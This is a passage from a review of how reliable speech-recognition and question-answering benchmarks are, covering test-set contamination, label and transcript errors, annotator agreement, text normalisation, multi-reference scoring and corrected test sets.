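All of WildASR's source recordings come from published collections, so developers may have trained their models on some of them. The Open ASR Leaderboard, a public ranking of recognisers on the website Hugging Face, has the same risk because it has relied on well-known public datasets. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026) checked 11 models on the leaderboard for signs that they had learned the tests themselves.

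In one check, they silenced names and numbers that nobody could guess from the rest of the sentence. If a model still wrote the missing word, it had probably memorised the transcript. In another, they found European Parliament recordings whose reference transcripts are wrong and counted how often a model repeated the mistake. They then generated speech with the correct words. If a model transcribed these correctly in an unfamiliar voice but repeated the old mistake in a voice like the original speaker's, it had apparently linked that voice to the transcript. They also checked whether models followed each dataset's spelling of words with two spellings that sound the same, such as "color" and "colour".

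Most of the models, including several near the top of the ranking, showed signs of having learned the tests in at least one check. The checks flagged different models, so a developer who runs only one could easily miss the problem. Signs from the spelling check are the least worrying, because a model can learn a dataset's conventions without memorising any recording. None of the checks measures how many points lower a model's WER is because it learned the tests.

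Hugging Face has added hidden test sets to the leaderboard, which prevents developers from training on them directly. However, outsiders can't check the transcripts for mistakes or find out which speakers a model fails on. The sets also aren't fully secret from companies that sell recognisers, because testers usually have to send the recordings to the companies' servers.

Ayllon and colleagues at Hume AI, a voice AI developer, built four private English test sets. Three contain clips from online videos: 230 for accents, 620 for emotional speech and 460 for background noise or music. The fourth has 15.4 hours of conversation from Hume's own recordings. At least three people corrected each clip's transcript. None of the 40 recognisers the team tested was Hume's, so the company had no product to favour in this part of the benchmark, although it did use its own software to find emotional and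 noisy clips.

ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 had the lowest average WER, at 6.7%, and Alibaba's open model Qwen3-ASR-1.7B was the best on conversation. The ranges for the ten best systems show how much the kind of speech still matters:

| Kind of speech | WER of the ten best systems |
|---|---|
| Native speakers of English | 4.4% to 7.0% |
| Speakers from countries such as India and Nigeria | 6.6% to 13.0% |
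| Conversation | 6.5% to 8.8% |
| Music in the background | 2.6% to 4.0% |
| Noise in the background | 12.5% to 19.5% |

The test has only ten clips for each of its 23 accents, or under three minutes of speech per accent. Ayllon and colleagues sensibly report results for large groups of accents rather than for each one. All ten systems made more errors on excited or amused speech than on angry or frightened speech, with Scribe's WER at 7.8% for the first pair and 4.2% for the second.

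### Realistic recordings and the causes of failure

Ayllon and colleagues attribute the large difference between noise and music to the speech in crowd noise, which a recogniser can't simply filter out. This is plausible, since babble greatly raised error rates in the replayed recordings described in the previous section. But the music and noise clips come from different videos. People often add music to narration recorded in a quiet room. Noise is more likely when someone films in a street or restaurant, where the speaker may also be shouting or standing far from the microphone. The comparison can't separate the effect of background speech from these other differences.

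That hardly matters to someone who needs subtitles for online videos. The clips combine noise, distance and raised voices roughly as real videos do, so the scores are a good guide to which recogniser to buy. A developer who wants to improve a recogniser needs to know which of the three to work on. WildASR's artificial effects are better for this, because the same recording exists with and without the echo, but the result depends on how realistic the simulation is.

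Sometimes examining the errors is enough to find their cause. *Decoding disparities* (2024) tested recognisers on conversations between nurses and patients at home. Amazon's general recogniser had a WER of 86% on utterances of fewer than five words and 37% on those of more than eleven. The main cause was speaker assignment rather than the lack of context in short utterances. The software assigned words to the wrong speaker, so even words it had recognised correctly counted as errors, and better recognition of short words would not have solved this.

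When the cause is not clear from the errors, researchers could turn natural failures into matched sets. They could ask the speaker of a badly transcribed clip to read the correct transcript aloud in a quiet room. If the errors disappeared, the cause would be the setting or the spontaneous delivery. If they remained, a second person with a more familiar accent could read the same words to show whether the voice or the vocabulary caused the errors. The researchers would also have to include clips that the recogniser had transcribed well, because some failures happen by chance and would disappear in any second recording.

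## Checking that the answer still holds in altered text

If a speaker reads the same transcript aloud twice, the correct output is the same both times. Editing a paragraph, however, may change the fact needed to answer the question. A model that answers correctly from the new text is then marked wrong against the old answer, which looks like a lack of robustness. A variant has label validity if its recorded answer is still correct. Researchers can check this with a program, ordinary readers or experts, at very different costs.

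### What a program can check

The cheapest check is to search the new text for the recorded answer, as Wu and colleagues did when they collected Wikipedia edits. Take this invented passage:

> Harrow Mill employed 140 people in 1901. It closed in 1926, after a fire.

The question is how many people worked at the mill in 1901, and the recorded answer is "140". An editor then finds the company's records and corrects the passage:

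> Harrow Mill employed 190 people in 1901, of whom 140 were women. It closed in 1926, after a fire.

The program still finds "140" and keeps the question. A model that correctly answers "190" from the altered text is then marked wrong, while one that has memorised the old answer is marked right.

The search is even less useful for other kinds of question. For the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0, the program looks for the plausible wrong answers that came with the dataset. Finding them shows that the wrong answers are still in the passage, but the editor may also have added the right one. Some tests have no answer string to search for, such as WikiWhy, a set of cause-and-effect questions that Wu and colleagues used in their study of context drift. They checked its edited passages but removed none.

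### Asking people to answer again

A more reliable method is to give people the edited passage and see whether they arrive at the recorded answer. Wu and colleagues did this with 210 examples from SQuAD 2.0 that at least one encoder model had answered correctly before the edit and incorrectly after it. Two students saw only the edited paragraph and the question. They copied the shortest stretch of text that answered it, or left a blank if they thought there was no answer. A third person answered the questions that only one of the two had got right, and the majority decided. By this test, 86% of the examples were valid.

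The two students' agreement was 0.77 on a scale called Cohen's kappa, which allows for the fact that two people will sometimes agree by luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which they agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two annotators, A and B, judge 100 invented items:

| | B: valid | B: invalid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: valid | 83 | 3 | 86 |
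| A: invalid | 3 | 11 | 14 |
| Total | 86 | 14 | 100 |

They agree on 94 items, so pₒ is 0.94. If both had assigned their 86 "valid" verdicts at random, they would have agreed on "valid" for 74% of the items (0.86 × 0.86) and on "invalid" for 2% (0.14 × 0.14), so pₑ is 0.76. Kappa is then 0.18 / 0.24, or 0.75. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

If each of the two students was right on about 86% of the examples, a kappa of 0.77 means that they agreed on about 94%, which would have left only a dozen examples for the third person. The same 94% agreement would give a kappa of 0.88 if half the examples were invalid, so the plain percentage is worth reporting as well. Kappa can't show that the annotators are correct, since two people may misread a passage in the same way.

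### How much of a loss could come from invalid questions

The other 14% could matter a great deal for the challenge sets, which Wu and colleagues also selected by model failures. On the 234 questions from the first version of SQuAD, GPT-4o lost 7.3 points, and Gemma 2 9B and GPT-3.5 each lost 7.7. Suppose 14% of those questions, or about 33, were invalid. A model that got all 33 right before the edit and received no credit for them afterwards would lose 14 points. Invalid questions could therefore account for all of these losses.

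That is a rough upper bound. The 210 examples, which came from SQuAD 2.0, are not the challenge set, and failure was defined slightly differently for them. A model may also have given the recorded answer to some invalid questions, perhaps from memory, and so lost no points on them. The students never answered the questions from the original paragraphs, so they might have missed some even before the edit. The true contribution may well be much smaller than 14 points, but the check can't establish that it is smaller than seven.

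Most models lost about 1% on the full sets, and one invalid question in a hundred could cause a loss of that size. The obvious remedy is to have people answer every question and then rescore the models on the questions with valid answers.

In the context-drift study's human check, people's accuracy did not consistently fall as similarity fell. This result is reassuring in a different way, because Wu and colleagues drew the questions at random, whether or not a model had failed on them, and the doctoral students who answered did not know the passages had been edited.

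This check supports the claim of a downward trend but not the accuracy figures. If 14% of the questions were invalid at every level of similarity, the models' scores would all be too low, but the trend would look much the same.

The two checks are compatible, because invalid questions are more common among the failures than among edited questions overall. If 2% of edited questions are invalid, and models fail on all of these and on one in eight of the valid ones, invalid questions make up 14% of the failures.

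### Filtering the SQuAD replications again

Miller and colleagues tested whether bad questions had affected their results on new sources of text. They accepted a question automatically if all three crowdworkers had given the same answer, and inspected others themselves. In the new Wikipedia set they inspected 1,894 questions, removed 85 and deleted faulty answers from 444. In the Amazon set they inspected 1,839, removed 46 and deleted faulty answers from 282.

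On the filtered questions, the models' average F1 score was 0.86 points higher for Wikipedia and 0.09 points lower for Amazon, and their ranking did not change. The average drop on the Wikipedia control therefore shrank from 1.5 points to about 0.6, while the drop on Amazon reviews stayed at about 17.5. Bad questions may explain much of the drop on Wikipedia, but none of the drop on Amazon.

The filtered sets had 5,574 and 6,471 questions, far fewer than the removals alone would leave, so they may differ from the full sets in other ways. The procedure would also miss any wrong answer that three crowdworkers agreed on.

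Throwing out every question on which the crowdworkers disagreed would have been a mistake, because it would have made the models look more robust even if every question had been valid. Miller and colleagues found that models' performance dropped less on questions with more agreement, presumably because those questions are easier.

### Errors in the original tests

Many recorded answers are wrong before anyone edits the text. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for errors in ten popular test sets, three of them made of text. They flagged examples where a model confidently predicted a different label from the recorded one. Five crowdworkers then reviewed each flagged example, or a sample of them in the largest sets. An example counted as an error if fewer than three workers supported the recorded label.

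Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, used experts rather than a model to find errors in MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. The 14 experts reviewed 100 random questions from each subject and found some kind of error in 57% of those in virology. Agreement between annotators on whether a question had an error varied by subject. Kappa was 1.0 in formal logic, where one can derive the answer, but only 0.67 in virology and 0.64 in human sexuality.

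For *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) cleaned samples from 15 older tests to make "platinum" versions, on which a perfect score should be possible. They ran several language models on the samples and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They then corrected wrong answers and removed faulty questions.

CoNLL-2003, the test of recognising names in Reuters stories, has at least five corrected versions. For one of them, *CleanCoNLL*, Rücker and Akbik (2023) linked names to their Wikipedia articles and checked the labels against the links.

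| Test set | Share with errors | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups (forum posts) | 1.1% | Northcutt and colleagues |
| IMDb film reviews | 2.9% | Northcutt and colleagues |
| Amazon reviews | 3.9% (estimate) | Northcutt and colleagues |
| MMLU | 6.5% (estimate) | Gema and colleagues |
| CoNLL-2003, test portion | 9.4% of labels | Rücker and Akbik |
| DROP | 19% of 250 questions | Vendrow and colleagues |
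| HotpotQA | 29% of 250 questions | Vendrow and colleagues |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 36% of 250 questions | Vendrow and colleagues |

The last three figures are so high partly because Vendrow and colleagues also removed questions with too many acceptable answers to list. Other questions made no sense, such as "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?", which a crowdworker had made unanswerable by changing "is" to "isn't". Models averaged 56.2 wrong answers on the 250 SQuAD 2.0 questions before the cleaning and 9.9 on the remaining 164 afterwards, so the apparent error rate fell from 22% to 6%. Wu and colleagues' 210 examples came from the same dataset, so some of their 14% may be due to faults in the original questions.

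As in the video study, labelling errors that affect both versions largely cancel out of the difference between a model's two scores, but they do not cancel in this way when two models are compared. Rücker and Akbik found that 47% of the predictions marked wrong for a leading model on the original CoNLL-2003 were correct, compared with 6% on their corrected version.

Reviewers also disagree about what the corrections should be. The first widely used correction, CoNLL++, fixed errors in 186 test sentences (5.4%), according to *Detecting Label Errors in Token Classification Data* (2022). (Liu and Ritter later gave the same name to their test set of stories from 2020.) A second correction, ReCoNLL, differs from the original CoNLL++ on 276 word labels. Rueda, Álvarez Mellado and Lignos (2024) settled these differences by hand in *CoNLL#*, choosing the CoNLL++ label in 69% of cases, the ReCoNLL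 label in 27% and neither in the rest.

Some corrections change the labelling rules as well as fixing mistakes. The original guidelines treat the name of a national sports team as a place, but a third version labels it as an organisation. A model trained on the old labels then loses points when it labels the team as a place.

### Changes in ranking

Correcting errors does not usually change how models rank. Northcutt and colleagues found rankings unaffected overall, though they compared them on only two image collections. The SQuAD models also kept their order after Miller and colleagues filtered the data.

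Gema and colleagues report large changes in ranking. In virology, Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th place to first when they left out the faulty questions. But the old places seem to come from a much longer list of models than the ten they ranked again, and among those ten Llama had been eighth. Only 43 of the 100 questions remained, and the scores imply that the models in first place got 40 right and the model in last place 37, a difference far too small to establish a ranking.

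Cleaning can't explain another of their results. In human sexuality, GPT-4's score fell from 91% to 43% when only the correct questions counted. Removing bad questions could cause that large a drop only if most of the questions were bad, so something else must have differed between the two tests, such as how GPT-4 gave its answers.

### Reviewing only the failures

Reviewing only the questions that a model got wrong saves a lot of work, but it can bias comparisons between models. Suppose two models are each marked wrong on 10 of 100 questions, and four of those 10 have wrong recorded answers, a different four for each model. If reviewers check only the first model's 10 and remove the four faulty questions, its score rises from 90% to 93.8% (90 of 96). The second model's score falls to 89.6% (86 of 96), because it had matched the wrong recorded answers on those four. The first model now leads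 by about four points, although the two were tied before the review.

Vendrow and colleagues reduced this problem by inspecting the failures of every model they tested. They acknowledge that faulty questions may remain where all the models gave the recorded answer. Memorisation makes this more likely, because a review of failures misses any question whose wrong answer the models have all learned. Gema and colleagues found that, in professional law and formal logic, some models did at least as well on faulty questions as on correct ones, and suggest that the models may have learned the wrong answers in training.

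Northcutt and colleagues used the image collection ImageNet to measure how much a selective review can miss. Experts reviewed about a thousand images that the program had not flagged and found problems with 16% of them, which raised the estimated error rate for the whole collection from 6% to about 20%. In more than half of these newly found problems, both the recorded label and another label were right, so the share of labels that were simply wrong was well below 20%.

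### Filtering with a model that is later tested

Researchers should not evaluate a model on questions it helped select, because the selection can bias its score in either direction. If they keep the questions it fails on, it will look worse than it is. Wu and colleagues tested six of their encoder models on challenge sets that those models had helped select. On the questions from the first version of SQuAD, these models lost between 12% and 32% of their F1 score, compared with 0.3% to 0.6% on the full set.

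The bias can also favour the model. On the ImageNet images with corrected labels, Northcutt and colleagues found that the usual ranking almost reversed. The large network NASNet fell from first place to 29th of 34, and the small ResNet-18 rose from last place to first. They suggest that larger models had learned the labellers' systematic mistakes. But they had used a ResNet-50 network to flag the images, and corrected a label only if people accepted the network's suggestion, so the new labels all came from ResNet-50. ResNet-50 rose to second place, and similar networks probably benefited too.

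The corrections to CoNLL-2003 may have a milder form of the same bias. Rücker and Akbik trained a leading type of model on part of the data, flagged names where its prediction differed from the label, and showed annotators both options. In the first round, they flagged 1,020 names and corrected 521 labels. An annotator who is unsure may lean towards the model's suggestion. Rücker and Akbik later checked 100 sentences by hand and found only about 1% of the labels wrong, but they drew those sentences from the ones on which versions of the dataset disagreed, so they would have missed errors common to all versions.

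### A review procedure

The evidence supports doing the work in this order:

1. Let a program discard the variants in which the recorded answer no longer occurs, then read a sample of the discards to see which harmless rewordings the rule excludes.
2. Choose the matched sets for human review before running any model. If the expected loss is only a point or two, review them all. Even if people find no invalid variants in a random sample of 200, the 95% Wilson interval for the invalid share extends to 1.9%, which is more than most models lost on the edited SQuAD paragraphs.
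3. Have two people answer each question from the variant and two others from the anchor, without seeing the recorded answer or knowing which version they have. If people also miss the question on the anchor, the edit is not to blame.
4. Ask a third person to settle disagreements, and an expert to approve any new answer. On the flagged ImageNet images, crowdworkers found errors about as often as experts did (42% against 41%) in a thirteenth of the time, but they more often accepted a suggested label when the experts thought that neither label was right.
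5. Put ambiguous questions in a separate group instead of deleting them, and report scores with and without that group.
6. Run the models only when the set is final, and publish human accuracy on both versions beside theirs. If surprising failures call for another look, mix in as many successes, so that the reviewers can't tell which answers the models got wrong.

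## Checking reference transcripts in speech

Two people can transcribe the same sentence differently without either being wrong, because a transcriber has to decide how to write every word, whereas someone labelling a photograph chooses one name for the whole picture. If a speaker says "I- I'm gonna, um, take two", one transcriber may write exactly that and another may write "I'm going to take two". Scored against the first transcript, the second has a WER of 50%, although both people heard every word correctly.

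Transcribers also mishear, and they often fail to notice a speaker's mistakes. *Human and Automatic Speech Recognition Performance on German Oral History Interviews* (Gref, Matthiesen and colleagues, 2022) reports that people tend to write what they understood, and unconsciously correct slips that a recogniser would write out. *Disfluencies and Human Speech Transcription Errors* (Zayats, Tran and colleagues, 2019) compares two transcripts of 1,126 telephone conversations from Switchboard. The newer transcript was a careful correction of the older one, and about 5% of the words differed, partly because the newer one had stricter rules for details such as broken-off words. Differences were most common where speakers repeated, corrected or restarted a phrase. Reference transcripts are therefore probably less reliable for spontaneous speech than for speech read aloud, which matters when researchers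 measure how much worse a recogniser does on spontaneous speech.

### How much transcribers disagree

For years, researchers cited 4% as the human error rate on Switchboard. Stolcke and Droppo (2017), in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*, point out that the usual source for this figure credits it to a "personal communication" and gives no further data. Their team at Microsoft measured the rate on Switchboard and on CallHome, a collection of calls between friends and family. Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017), in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, then repeated the measurement for IBM:

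| Transcript | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| IBM's weakest transcriber, before a check | 6.1% | 8.7% |
| IBM's weakest transcriber, after a check | 5.6% | 7.8% |
| IBM's best transcriber, before a check | 5.3% | 6.9% |
| IBM's best transcriber, after a check | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| Microsoft's recogniser | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's recogniser | 5.5% | 10.3% |

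Microsoft used its ordinary commercial service, in which one person transcribes and another corrects. Both worked on each utterance without hearing the rest of the conversation. IBM's supplier chose three transcribers with good records, who worked independently and spent 12 to 14 hours on each hour of speech. A fourth then checked their work. According to Stolcke and Droppo, IBM's transcribers could also hear the whole conversation, which may explain why they did so much better than Microsoft's on CallHome.

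Microsoft's recogniser made slightly fewer errors than Microsoft's transcribers, but more than IBM's best transcriber. Whether machines had matched people in 2017 therefore depended on how carefully the people had transcribed.

How robust a recogniser looks relative to people also depends on which transcribers it is compared with. From Switchboard to CallHome, the error rate rose by 5.4 percentage points for Microsoft's transcribers, 1.7 for IBM's best transcriber and 4.8 for IBM's recogniser. The recogniser therefore looks as robust as people when compared with Microsoft's transcribers, but much less robust when compared with IBM's best.

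IBM's 5.1% is a little too low, because the team picked the best transcriber by their score on the test itself. All these figures measure disagreement with a reference that other people wrote, so some of the "errors" may be mistakes in the reference. Zayats and colleagues cite an earlier study in which very careful transcribers differed on 4.1% to 4.5% of words and quick ones on 9.6%. Among the careful transcribers, 95% of disagreements were judgement calls about contractions, hesitations, and fast or unclear speech, and more care would not settle most of those.

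For the German interviews, three museum employees independently corrected the same machine transcript of ten hours of speech. Any two of them differed on 7.8% to 9.5% of words. The range fell to 7.4% to 9.1% when hesitation sounds were left out, and to 6.5% to 8.5% when capitalization was also ignored, so most of the disagreement was about the words themselves. Disagreement would probably have been greater without the shared draft, because any machine error that all three overlooked counts as agreement.

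Gref and colleagues also scored one recogniser against each person's transcript. On one part of the interviews, its WER was 16.6% against one transcriber's version and 18.5% against another's. When they trained the recogniser further on one transcriber's work, its WER fell by 0.3 points against all three references. The choice of transcriber can thus change a score by about two points without affecting a comparison between scores that use the same reference.

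### Finding mistakes in a transcript

A second pass over a transcript can miss most of the errors. IBM's checker removed only 1% to 10% of those each transcriber made. Comparing independent transcripts is more informative because every disagreement shows where to listen again, but each extra transcript costs as much as the first. Researchers have therefore tried using programs to pick out the sentences that need rechecking.

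In *Exploring Methods for the Automatic Detection of Errors in Manual Transcription*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2019) tested error-detection methods on 11,903 Mandarin sentences, 1,810 of which had transcription errors that people had later corrected. The most accurate method runs a recogniser that is strongly biased towards the words in the transcript. If it still recognises different words, the transcript is suspect.

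At its balanced setting, this method missed 32% of the faulty sentences and wrongly flagged 32% of the correct ones. It would flag about 4,460 sentences, of which about 1,230 had errors. A reviewer would have to listen to 37% of the recordings to find 68% of the faulty sentences, which is better than picking sentences at random. The method also can't detect when a word has been transcribed as another that sounds like it, and such words are common in Mandarin.

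Several modern recognisers together do better. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* uses a panel of four and flags a word only if all four disagree with the reference transcript. On the English test set of VoxPopuli, a collection of European Parliament speeches, the panel found errors in 40% of the clips, affecting about 3% of the words. On a subset that people had corrected, 93% of the panel's changes matched human corrections.

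*Voice of India* (2026), a test for Indian languages, uses a looser rule. It flags a passage if at least four of eight leading recognisers produce the same wording and that wording is not among the accepted ones. A person should still make the final decision, because recognisers can make the same mistake. Adopting the shared wording automatically would also favour the recognisers that produced it, much as the corrected ImageNet labels favoured the network that had suggested them.

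Before checking the transcripts for WildASR, Tay and colleagues discarded unintelligible clips, speakers whose age or accent was missing or ambiguous in the records, and noisy recordings of children. They then checked transcripts by hand, and where they had cut a recording off mid-sentence, they shortened the transcript to match. Removing the noisy recordings makes it easier to attribute recognition errors to the children's voices, but it also makes the test easier than recognizing speech in a real classroom. Tay and colleagues do not report how many transcripts they corrected or how often the checkers agreed, so it is hard to estimate how many transcript errors remain.

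### Checking speech read from a script

If the speaker reads a sentence from a screen, nobody has to transcribe the recording. A reviewer only has to check whether the speaker said what was written.

Common Voice volunteers listen to a clip, read the sentence and vote on whether they match. The project accepts a clip after two votes in favour and rejects it after two against. If each listener independently overlooks a particular misreading one time in five, about 10% of clips with that misreading will still be accepted. Listeners may also reject correct recordings in accents they find hard to follow, which would make the test easier than it should be.

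Rejecting a clip only because it doesn't match the script also loses a usable recording. For Artificial Analysis' *AA-WER v2.0* (2026), a speech test from a company that compares AI models, people read out requests to voice assistants and then edited the script to match what they had said. Staff reviewed about 1,300 recordings, kept 469 and checked all of their transcripts by hand.

Matched recordings reduce the work further, because a transcript checked once for a LibriSpeech recording also applies to every version that Richey and colleagues made by replaying that recording.

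### Text normalisation

Even a perfect transcript can produce false errors if the recogniser follows different conventions. Before scoring, researchers therefore usually run both texts through a normaliser, a program that rewrites them in a common form. Here is an invented example:

| | Reference transcript | Recogniser's output |
|---|---|---|
| As written | Um, I'm going to send Dr. Lee 20 copies on the 3rd. | I am gonna lend doctor Lee twenty copies on the third |
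| Normalised | i am going to send doctor lee 20 copies on the 3rd | i am going to lend doctor lee 20 copies on the 3rd |

As written, the two texts differ by eight errors in twelve words, a WER of 67%. After normalisation, the only error left is "lend" for "send", and the WER falls to 8%.

The most widely used normaliser for English came with Whisper. Whisper's developers at OpenAI looked for harmless differences that had counted as errors and wrote rules to remove them. These rules cut WER by up to 50% on several datasets, usually because the reference transcripts had a quirk, such as a space inside contractions.

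They also warned that rules written while looking at Whisper's output might favour Whisper. To test this, they compared their normaliser with the one from the Stanford study of Black and white speakers. The two had similar effects on most datasets, but on WSJ, CallHome and Switchboard, OpenAI's normaliser lowered Whisper's WER significantly more than other models'. For example, it treats "you're" and "you are" as the same, but the Stanford normaliser does not. Some of Whisper's lead over wav2vec 2.0 on those three datasets may therefore come from the scoring.

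Using one normaliser for every system, as *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025) does, at least stops developers from writing special rules for each test. But a model can learn a test's conventions by itself. LibriSpeech has "any one" in some books and "anyone" in others, although the two sound the same. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* reports that eight of 11 recognisers matched the reference spelling more often than chance.

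Sedukhin and Kostin (2026), in *asr_eval*, found a similar effect during training. They fine-tuned Whisper models on Russian voice messages and tested them at intervals on 500 clips from the same collection. After step 800, the medium-sized model's WER appeared to have improved by about 3% against the original transcripts, whichever normaliser they used, but it had not improved against new transcripts that allowed every acceptable spelling. The model had apparently learned how the collection's transcribers spelled words, including a common swear word, without getting better at recognising speech.

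A normaliser can also remove too much. A rule that deletes "like" as a filler word may delete it from "I like it" too. Artificial Analysis extended Whisper's rules so that "7:00pm" matches "7pm", but kept leading zeros because they matter in account codes.

### Scoring against several transcripts

Researchers can accept more than one human transcript instead of writing more rules. In *Style-agnostic evaluation of ASR using multiple reference transcripts*, McNamara, del Río Fernández and colleagues (2024) obtained two transcripts for each of 16 podcast episodes. One was verbatim, with every stutter and "um", and the other was lightly edited for readability. They aligned the two and accepted either version wherever they differed.

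OpenAI's commercial recogniser had a word error rate (WER) of 11.2% against the verbatim transcript. Removing filler words, stutters and repetitions from both texts and applying Whisper's normaliser lowered this only to 9.2%. These rules missed differences such as long repeated phrases and people talking over each other. Accepting either transcript lowered the WER to 5.5%.

McNamara and colleagues did the same for ten hours of company earnings calls with speakers from many countries. The results for OpenAI's recogniser show how much a robustness measurement can depend on the style of the transcript:

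| Reference | Podcasts | Earnings calls | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim transcript | 11.21% | 13.11% | +1.90 |
| Edited transcript | 9.62% | 6.41% | −3.21 |
| Either transcript | 5.45% | 4.50% | −0.95 |
| Only the words on which both agree | 4.43% | 3.83% | −0.60 |

The recogniser's scores on earnings calls and podcasts differ by less than a point when researchers use both the verbatim and the edited transcripts. Using only the verbatim transcripts, they would conclude that it performs poorly on earnings calls, while the edited transcripts alone would lead them to conclude that it performs much better on earnings calls than on podcasts.

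The ranking also changed. On the earnings calls, the recogniser made by Rev, a transcription company, had the lowest WER against each transcript separately, provided it was set to the matching style. When either transcript was accepted, OpenAI's recogniser had the lowest WER (4.5%, compared with 5.3% for the better of Rev's two settings). McNamara and colleagues work at Rev, and Rev's transcribers wrote the references, so any bias probably favoured the company, which makes OpenAI's lead more convincing.

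Accepting more answers can only lower a correctly calculated WER, so a lower score doesn't by itself show that the test is better. If one transcriber misheard a word, a recogniser that makes the same mistake gets credit for it. A second transcript also roughly doubles the cost. McNamara and colleagues suggest that, with three or more transcripts, voting could correct human errors rather than accept them as right answers.

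Sedukhin and Kostin need only one annotator, who lists the acceptable alternatives for a word and marks unclear passages with a wildcard that matches anything. About half of the short clips of voice messages needed at least one such mark, whereas in clear speech only 1% to 2% of words can be written in more than one way. Ordinary transcripts therefore exaggerate the gap in recognition accuracy between clear and messy speech. Wildcards can also hide a real gap, because errors on the words that are hardest to hear are not counted. Sedukhin and Kostin advise against using wildcards when the words are known, for example when a researcher has added noise to a clean recording.

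In languages without a settled spelling, even a careful transcriber can't always be consistent. Faetar, a minority language of southern Italy, is an extreme case. *Investigating Transcription Normalization in the Faetar ASR Benchmark* (2025) warns that the inconsistent test transcripts may set an "irreducible error rate" that no recogniser can get below.

### How faulty transcripts distort a robustness gap

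Suppose the reference transcripts are wrong for 1% of the words in a set of clean recordings and 6% of the words in a set of difficult ones. A recogniser that made no mistakes would have a WER of 1% on the first set and 6% on the second. It would seem to do five points worse on difficult speech, entirely because of errors in the references.

For a real recogniser, the effect depends on where the mistakes fall. Say that it gets 4% of the words wrong on the clean set and 10% on the difficult one, and that all errors are substitutions. The true gap is then 6 points:

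| Mistakes in the references | WER, clean set | WER, difficult set | Measured gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| On words the recogniser gets right | 5.0% | 16.0% | 11.0 |
| Independent of the recogniser's mistakes | 5.0% | 15.4% | 10.4 |
| On words the recogniser gets wrong in another way | 4.0% | 10.0% | 6.0 |
| Identical to some of the recogniser's mistakes | 3.0% | 4.0% | 1.0 |

Errors in the references can therefore make a recogniser look much less or much more robust than it is. The transcripts of Wang and colleagues' Mandarin sentences had errors amounting to 4.1% of the words, but correcting them lowered a recogniser's WER only from 11.6% to 10.7%. The recogniser must also have got many of the mistranscribed words wrong, either differently or by making the same mistake as the transcriber.

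In matched recordings, most of this distortion cancels out when the two WERs are subtracted, as it did for mislabelled video frames. If 3% of the words in the shared transcript are wrong, independently of the recogniser's mistakes, the recogniser in this example has measured WERs of 6.9% and 12.7%, a gap of 5.8 points that is close to the true gap of 6. The relative increase is still misleading, because errors appear to have grown by a factor of 1.8 when they grew by a factor of 2.5.

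Even matched recordings can give misleading results if a model has learned the transcripts' mistakes. The transcripts of VoxPopuli often leave out an opening "thank you, Mr President", and some recognisers have learned to do the same. In *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, the six recognisers with the lowest WERs on VoxPopuli (5.4% to 5.8%) reproduced between 18% and 30% of the flagged mistakes, while every recogniser with a WER of 6.5% or more reproduced at most 10%.

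Adding noise to the recordings stopped some recognisers from copying mistakes in the reference transcripts. If 3% of the reference words were wrong and a recogniser had been copying 30% of those mistakes, its WER would rise by up to 0.9 points once it wrote what the speaker had said instead, and a robustness test would count that rise as a loss.

### Corrected test sets

In February 2026, Artificial Analysis published corrected transcripts for parts of two public test sets. They cover 628 clips from VoxPopuli and six calls from Earnings-22, the collection of earnings calls that McNamara and colleagues also used. Reviewers restored missing words, corrected misheard ones and kept speakers' repetitions and grammatical slips, but deleted broken-off words because there is no agreed way to write them.

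The average WER fell by 3.5 points on VoxPopuli and 5.6 on the earnings calls. Some systems gained much more than others:

| System | Change on VoxPopuli | Change on Earnings-22 |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper (large, version 3) | −5.1 | −6.4 |
| Voxtral Small | −4.6 | −6.4 |
| Voxtral Mini | −4.1 | −6.8 |

Correcting the VoxPopuli transcripts lowered Rev AI's WER by 5.4 points, the largest improvement, and raised that of Google's Chirp 2 by 1.4, a relative shift of 6.8 points. Changes of this size can easily reorder a ranking, since the three best systems on the corrected clips are only 0.1 points apart, at 1.7% to 1.8%. Chirp 2 may have been reproducing patterns in the old transcripts, but its score alone doesn't prove that. About 3% of the words in the original transcripts were wrong, so no system could have scored as low as 1.7% on them without repeating some of the mistakes.

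The corrections also favour a particular style of transcription, so a recogniser that shortens "the the" to "the" is now marked wrong, although a reader of subtitles might prefer its version. On Earnings-22, the best three systems have WERs of 4.1%, 4.4% and 4.9%, but these are based on only six calls, and a different selection could well have changed the order.

Artificial Analysis dropped a third test set, the distant-microphone recordings of the AMI meetings, because correcting it would have required too many judgement calls. If the headset recordings share the faulty transcripts, Whisper's true error rates on both AMI microphones are probably lower than the measured ones, and the true ratio of the distant-microphone error rate to the headset error rate is probably higher.

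## Whether artificial noise can stand in for natural variation

A program can make thousands of noisy copies of a recording with almost no effort, while people have to find and review natural variants. Synthetic perturbations could save work in two independent ways. Scores on them might predict scores on natural variants, and training on them might improve models' performance on natural variants.

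### The case for synthetic tests

Shah and colleagues built Speech Robust Bench around 114 perturbations. Most of the test consists of clean recordings altered by a program, with changes from background noise and echo to special effects and adversarial attacks. Shah and colleagues accept that natural recordings may give a good idea of a recogniser's average performance, but argue that they rarely reveal its particular weaknesses. A Common Voice clip may combine a cheap microphone, a noisy room and a mispronounced word, with no record of which it contains. In a synthetic test, the researcher knows which change was made and can vary its strength. Speech Robust Bench, for example, adds background noise at four levels, with the speech 10, 20, 30 or 40 decibels louder than the noise.

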